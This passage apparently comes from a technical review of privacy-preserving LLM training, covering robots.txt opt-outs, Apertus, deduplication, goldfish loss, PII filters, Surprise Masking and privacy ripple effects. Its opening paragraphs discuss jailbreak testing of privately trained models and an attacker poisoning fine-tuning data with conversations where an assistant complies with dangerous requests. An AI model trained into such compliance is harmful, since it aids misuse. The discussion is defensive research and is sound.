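The image results are a poor basis for predicting how privately trained language models would respond to jailbreaks, because they concern tiny changes to pixels, while a jailbreak can rewrite the whole request. They do suggest that a test could mislead if it relies on the model's gradients, as some automated jailbreak methods do. If private training makes those gradients less useful, the attack could fail without the model being any safer. Researchers should therefore also try prompts written by people and prompts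 that worked on other models. Boenisch and colleagues found that altered images transferred better from ordinary networks to private ones than in the other direction.

An attacker could also plant conversations in which an assistant complies with dangerous requests. If chatbots behave like the film-review classifier, private fine-tuning would protect against a few dozen such conversations among tens of thousands, but not against a few thousand.

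## Training with less data: opt-outs, filters and redaction

Developers can also keep unwanted text, such as a planted conversation or a stranger's phone number, out of a model by deleting it before training. The methods range from leaving out whole websites to skipping a few tokens within a document. They don't add noise or clip each example's gradient, so they take much less compute than differential privacy (DP). Their effect on capability depends on what else the deleted text contained and whether the model can learn it from other data.

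### Leaving out websites that object

Website owners can ask AI companies not to use their pages by blocking the companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, in a file called robots.txt. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a model gets when its developer obeys these requests, and called the difference the "data compliance gap". They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the pages dated from years earlier. This removed 8% of the tokens, and news, science and health publishers lost the most.

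They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, so having less data can't explain any gap between them. For a third model, the team also removed 1,158 news publishers.

| Training data | Average of ten tests | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande (working out pronouns) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 42.5 | 32.0 | 34.1 | 52.2 |
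| Without opt-outs | 42.8 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 57.5 |
| Without opt-outs or news | 42.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 55.2 |

The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%. On the other nine tests it averages 41.1, and the model trained on everything averages 41.4. Differences this small are probably noise. But a model that scores 32% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, has little knowledge, so these tests might not reveal a loss that would matter in a larger model. The compliant model also did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead language models.

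Removing the news publishers did not hurt the model, even on political claims or facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues attribute this to other sites republishing the articles. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or tokens with a New York Times page, and 0.267% still did after the opt-outs. Such copying helps the model keep its knowledge but harms privacy, because a person's details can stay in the data after the original site has opted out.

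The loss of specialist knowledge was greater. In a second experiment, the team trained a compliant model on 1.6 trillion tokens and then added back blocked pages from one field during the last 100 billion tokens.

| Pages added back | PubMedQA | Health and science claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |

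Medical pages raised the two scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. In a shorter version with 100 billion tokens, they lowered the first score by 0.4 points and raised the second by 0.6. The effect of medical pages is therefore small and may only appear after long training.

The gain in protection was small too. When both models were given the first 256 tokens of New York Times articles, the compliant model's longest exact match with the rest of the article was on average 8% shorter than the other model's. The compliant model correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 questions about the articles, compared with 28.9% for the other model. That difference of 14 questions could easily be due to chance.

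### What the gap leaves out

The "non-compliant" dataset was already partly compliant, because FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose crawler skips any site that blocks it at the time. Fan and colleagues therefore measured the effect of honouring opt-outs that came after the crawl. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found that in October 2026, between 0.7% and 3.8% of the sites that Common Crawl had recorded in five central European countries opted out of AI training. A random sample from the Slovak registry showed that the Common Crawl list had missed about a third of that country's opt-outs. A developer who had ignored robots.txt from the start would probably lose more by complying.

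Opt-outs are also a blunt way to protect people, because the people mentioned on a website don't control whether it opts out. Often the website's owner hasn't made that choice either. Lawenda traced 15% to 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country, to default settings at web platforms and hosting companies. Whether a dentist's patient reviews end up in a training set can depend on which company runs the dentist's website.

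### Apertus

The largest openly documented attempt to combine these methods is Apertus, a family of Swiss language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe how they trained both on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They took four precautions:

1. They checked the robots.txt files of the largest web domains in January 2025 and removed blocked sites from crawls going back to 2013. This cost about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.
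2. They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, except in maths and code.
3. In nine languages, they removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. (They exempted some collections that other filters had already narrowed to educational text.)
4. They trained with the goldfish loss, which skips some tokens to prevent recitation.

The table compares the models with others before instruction training. The last column averages seven tests, several of them about regional knowledge in many languages, which suits Apertus.

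| Model | Language understanding | MMLU | All knowledge tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 60.5 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 63.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 71.9 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 | 72.5 |

The smaller Apertus model is competitive, but the larger one trails Llama by almost 11 points on MMLU. This gap can't be attributed to compliance, because the models differ in their data, languages, architecture and optimiser. The Apertus team also suspected that it had set the 70B model's learning rate too low.

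The next version supports that suspicion. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training the same models with the same opt-out rules and goldfish settings, but with newer data. For the 70B model they also doubled the peak learning rate, which worked better in their tests. The 8B model's score rose from 47% to 66% on school maths problems and from 49% to 82% on short programming tasks. Since the precautions didn't change, they can't have caused the weaknesses that went away. On reasoning, maths and code, the new 8B model averages 53.1, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 3 7B and 71.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. Nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap comes from compliance without a second Apertus trained on unfiltered data. The closest available evidence is a set of trial runs in which the team compared data mixtures first without the compliance filters and later with them,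 but on models of different sizes.

The effect of honoring opt-outs also depends heavily on what counts as permission. Hernández-Cano and colleagues treated a site as usable if they could not find its robots.txt file. For a large collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues calculated that excluding known opt-outs removes about 2% of the material, while keeping only sites in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96%. The finding that compliance has almost no effect therefore applies only when sites with no known opt-out are treated as having given permission.

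### Removing repeats

Deduplication removes extra copies of the same text. To remove exact copies, a developer computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. To remove near-copies, the developer breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and, when two documents share most of their runs, drops one of them.

Deduplication should help privacy a good deal, because when models, including VaultGemma, reproduce training text, it is mostly text that appears many times in the data. It should also do little harm to knowledge, because an exact copy contains no new facts and independent reports of the same fact stay in the data.

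Personal details often repeat across documents that are otherwise different. If a plumber's mobile number is in the footer of 300 different pages, removing duplicate documents leaves all 300 copies in place. A developer would have to deduplicate short passages instead, which risks deleting common phrases that the model needs.

### Skipping tokens

The goldfish loss lets a model read a whole passage but stops it learning to predict some of the tokens. Ordinary training minimises the average of −log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where P is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. The goldfish version is

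loss = −(1/|G|) · Σ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. Apertus skipped one token in 50.

Apertus chose which tokens to skip with a hash, a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each position, so the same tokens are skipped every time a passage repeats. If the skips were random, a passage that appeared 100 times would have different gaps each time, and the model would eventually learn every token. To recite 500 tokens, the model has to predict about ten that it never learned to predict there. If it gets each one right half the time, it will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

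To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues put passages from old books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They gave the trained models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and measured how much of the next 500 tokens the models reproduced in order. With 500 tokens of context, the 70B model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times. The output was repetitive, which can hide memorisation, so the team repeated the test with more random sampling. The text was then as varied as normal writing, and the scores were 0.175 and 0.180.

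These results are impressive, but there is no 70B Apertus trained without the goldfish loss for comparison, so it is unclear how much the loss contributed. Its effect on accuracy is also hard to isolate. The team reports that the effect is minimal, but their main comparison, on a 3-billion-parameter model, also changed the optimiser and architecture.

The method failed on 22 of 10,672 passages, all from famous works such as the Bible, the US Constitution and Shakespeare's plays. The web has many slightly different versions of these, and even an extra line break changes the hash. The gaps then fall in different places, so the model learns tokens from one version that it skips in another.

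Personal details have the same problem, and they are also short. A five-token phone number has a 90% chance of containing no gap. If it does contain one, the next page with the number will probably have different text before it, so the gaps will differ too. At Apertus's setting, the goldfish loss protects a novel much better than it protects a phone number.

### Finding personal details

The oldest way to remove personal details is pattern matching. For example, a rule might identify an email address as a run of permitted characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Such rules are fast enough for trillions of tokens, but they make many mistakes. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote improved rules, ran them on the Pile and checked a sample of the matches by hand to estimate how many were genuine.

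| Type | Matches | Probably genuine | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 0.17 million | 0.03 million | 17% |

One false match was 2147483647, a number that programmers use constantly and that begins with a Dallas area code. A million wrong replacements hardly matter among 383 billion tokens, but they do the most damage in maths and code, where changing one number can make a whole text wrong. Apertus therefore exempted those datasets, which left any real addresses in them. The check also counted only false matches, so it doesn't measure how many genuine details the rules missed.

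Those details are worth removing because models can reproduce them. Given up to 80 preceding tokens, Pythia 6.9B, which was trained on the Pile, exactly completed 13.6% of 483 details confirmed by hand, including almost 20% of the email addresses. Even a model with 160 million parameters completed 2.7% of the full set.

Pattern matching can't find names, because "Rose" may be a person, a flower or a verb. A trained detector can use the context. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, describe a detector that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It started as a small language model that predicted the next token. OpenAI then retrained it to label every token in a text at once, using up to 128 tokens on either side. The labels cover eight categories:

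- names of private people
- postal addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web addresses
- dates
- account numbers
- secrets such as passwords

Each label gives a token's category and whether it is the first, a middle, the last or the only token in an item such as a name. A final step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which prevents errors such as marking the end of a name before its start. Developers can adjust this step to redact more or less text.

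According to its model card, the filter can miss uncommon names and regional naming customs, may do worse outside English, and sometimes redacts public places. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it is more likely to miss people whose names were rare in its training data. Redaction could therefore protect people with common names better than others. The filter also has no category for illness, religion or politics. The sentence "the vicar's wife has early-onset Parkinson's" contains nothing it is designed to redact, though people in the village would know who she is.

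### Masking what surprises a public model

Surprise Masking, also from OpenAI, does not need a list of categories. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, reason that private information is hard to predict for a model that has never seen it. In their main version, the method works like this:

1. Run each document through a public reference model and record the probability it gives to every token.
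2. For each run of four tokens, average the surprise, which is −log of the probability.
3. Mask a token if all the four-token runs that contain it are above a chosen threshold, and mask repeats of the same string too.
4. Train the new model as usual, but leave the masked tokens out of the loss. They remain visible as context.

If the reference model gives each token of an ordinary line of code a probability of 50% and each token of a password a probability of 0.1%, the average surprise is 0.7 for the code and 6.9 for the password. With a threshold of 4, the new model would be trained on the code but not the password.

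Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on 11,250 conversations about a programming library that was newer than its training data. They planted 100 invented private values, such as usernames and account numbers, each in 100 conversations. An attacker who knew roughly the first three quarters of a value made 128 attempts to complete it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attacker approximately recovered 66.3% of the values. Surprise Masking reduced this to 21% at an intermediate threshold and 2.3% at the strictest one. Masking the same number of tokens at random never reduced the recovery rate below 66%.

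The model still learned to use the library, although its coding scores varied enough between runs that a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Among the alternatives, the goldfish loss reduced extraction but also greatly reduced coding ability, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter preserved coding ability but prevented little of the extraction.

The method also worked on habits that no list of personal details would include. The team gave ten invented programmers a harmless quirk each, such as unnecessary brackets. The model showed a programmer's quirk in 23.6% of tasks after ordinary fine-tuning and in 1.3% after Surprise Masking.

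The method can leave in a mobile number that is already all over the web, because the reference model may find it easy to predict. Tyagi and colleagues accept this because they don't count public information as private. The method may also mask new facts, which is a more serious problem for a developer who wants to teach them to a model. On ContinuousBench, the weight of an invented creature would be about as hard to predict as a password, so the method would probably mask both. The coding test is easier for the method, because the names in a new library recur throughout each program and may soon become predictable. The 2.3% result is good evidence for teaching a model a skill from private data, but weak evidence for teaching it the contents of hospital records.

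Surprise Masking is also less suitable for cleaning a dataset for publication. Masking a few harmless words does little damage during training, but every word wrongly deleted from a published dataset is a loss. On a benchmark with 82 types of personal information, Surprise Masking's F1 score was at most 0.29. The Privacy Filter scored 0.33 with its standard settings and 0.51 with a tuned threshold, and another detector, which the team had fine-tuned, scored 0.79.

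### When removing one person's details exposes another's

Deleting some people's details from training data can make a model reveal other people's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts, collected the real addresses it produced, deleted these from the data and fine-tuned a fresh copy. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. It took four rounds of deletion before the same prompts yielded no new addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect.

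To rule out chance, the team also retrained the model five times without deleting anything. These models revealed fewer new addresses than the ones trained after a deletion. The newly exposed addresses had been easy for the original model to predict, which suggests it had already nearly memorised them.

Adding addresses to the training data also increases leaks, including leaks of addresses that were already there. With random sampling, a model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, while one trained on all of them revealed 283. A tenth of the addresses were in every dataset, and adding the others raised the number revealed from this group by a factor of up to about 7.5.

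Together, the two experiments suggest that developers should remove a whole category of details, such as addresses, where possible. Deleting only the addresses of people who complain protects those people but may shift the risk to others who did not know they had reason to complain.

Later training can also expose details that seemed safe. In the same study, Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an address became extractable only after the model had trained on further text with similar names. When they removed the text with matching names and repeated that stage of training, all but ten of these cases disappeared. A filter that deletes complete email addresses but leaves names would not remove the text that triggers these leaks. Testing a model straight after it has seen the sensitive data can therefore miss leaks that appear after the next round of fine-tuning.

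### Effects on toxicity and bias

Filtering toxic text out of the training data might make a model more polite, but it could also make it worse at recognising abuse. Apertus is a weak test of either effect because the table gives its scores after instruction training, which also shaped its behaviour. Higher scores are better in the first two columns and worse in the third.

| Model | Recognising implied hate speech | Avoiding stereotyped answers | Plain harmful requests answered |
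| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 8B | 80.2% | 63.9% | 16.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 85.1% | 63.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.7% | 73.6% | 18.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 70.3% | 67.4% | 10.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 78.0% | 76.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.4% | 72.0% | 24.7% |

Both Apertus models recognise implied hate speech less well than comparison models of similar size, as we would expect if they had read less of it. But the 70B model scores ten points lower than the 8B model after the same filtering, so filtering can't be the only cause. On a test of how often models produce toxic text unprompted, both scored 0.2%. Many other models also scored below 1%, so the test had little room to show a benefit from filtering.

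The filter might also remove text by or about minorities. To train the classifier, the team counted a text as toxic if human or automatic labels scored it above zero for bias about race, gender, sexuality, religion or disability, or for violence. A woman's account of racist abuse she suffered uses many of the same words as the abuse itself. The filter also deletes a fixed 5% of documents, however many are toxic. If only 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four fifths of the deleted documents are harmless.

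If much of that harmless text is about minorities, the model will know less about them. DP can cause the same disparity. The Apertus scores can't show whether this happened. The stereotype test measures whether a model relies on prejudice when a question is ambiguous, and a model could pass it while knowing very little about the group.

### Deletion compared with noise

Skipping one token in 50 and dropping 8% of the English text are small sacrifices compared with the amount of data VaultGemma needed. It took about 53,000 tokens per parameter to reach the level of GPT-2, while Apertus 70B trained on about 210.

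Deletion, however, offers no guarantee, and a better attack on Surprise Masking might recover more than 2.3% of the values. In principle, DP also avoids the problem that Borkar and colleagues found, because its limit on what a model can reveal about Anna's record holds whichever other records are in the data. Her neighbours can opt out without weakening that limit.

Each approach also covers cases that the other handles badly. A pattern-matching rule can delete the plumber's number from all 300 pages, whereas a DP guarantee that covers one page at a time would give little protection to a number repeated that often. DP can protect the sentence about the vicar's wife, which no detector would flag, as long as it appears in only one or two records. A developer who can train with DP therefore still has good reason to remove duplicates and obvious identifiers first.
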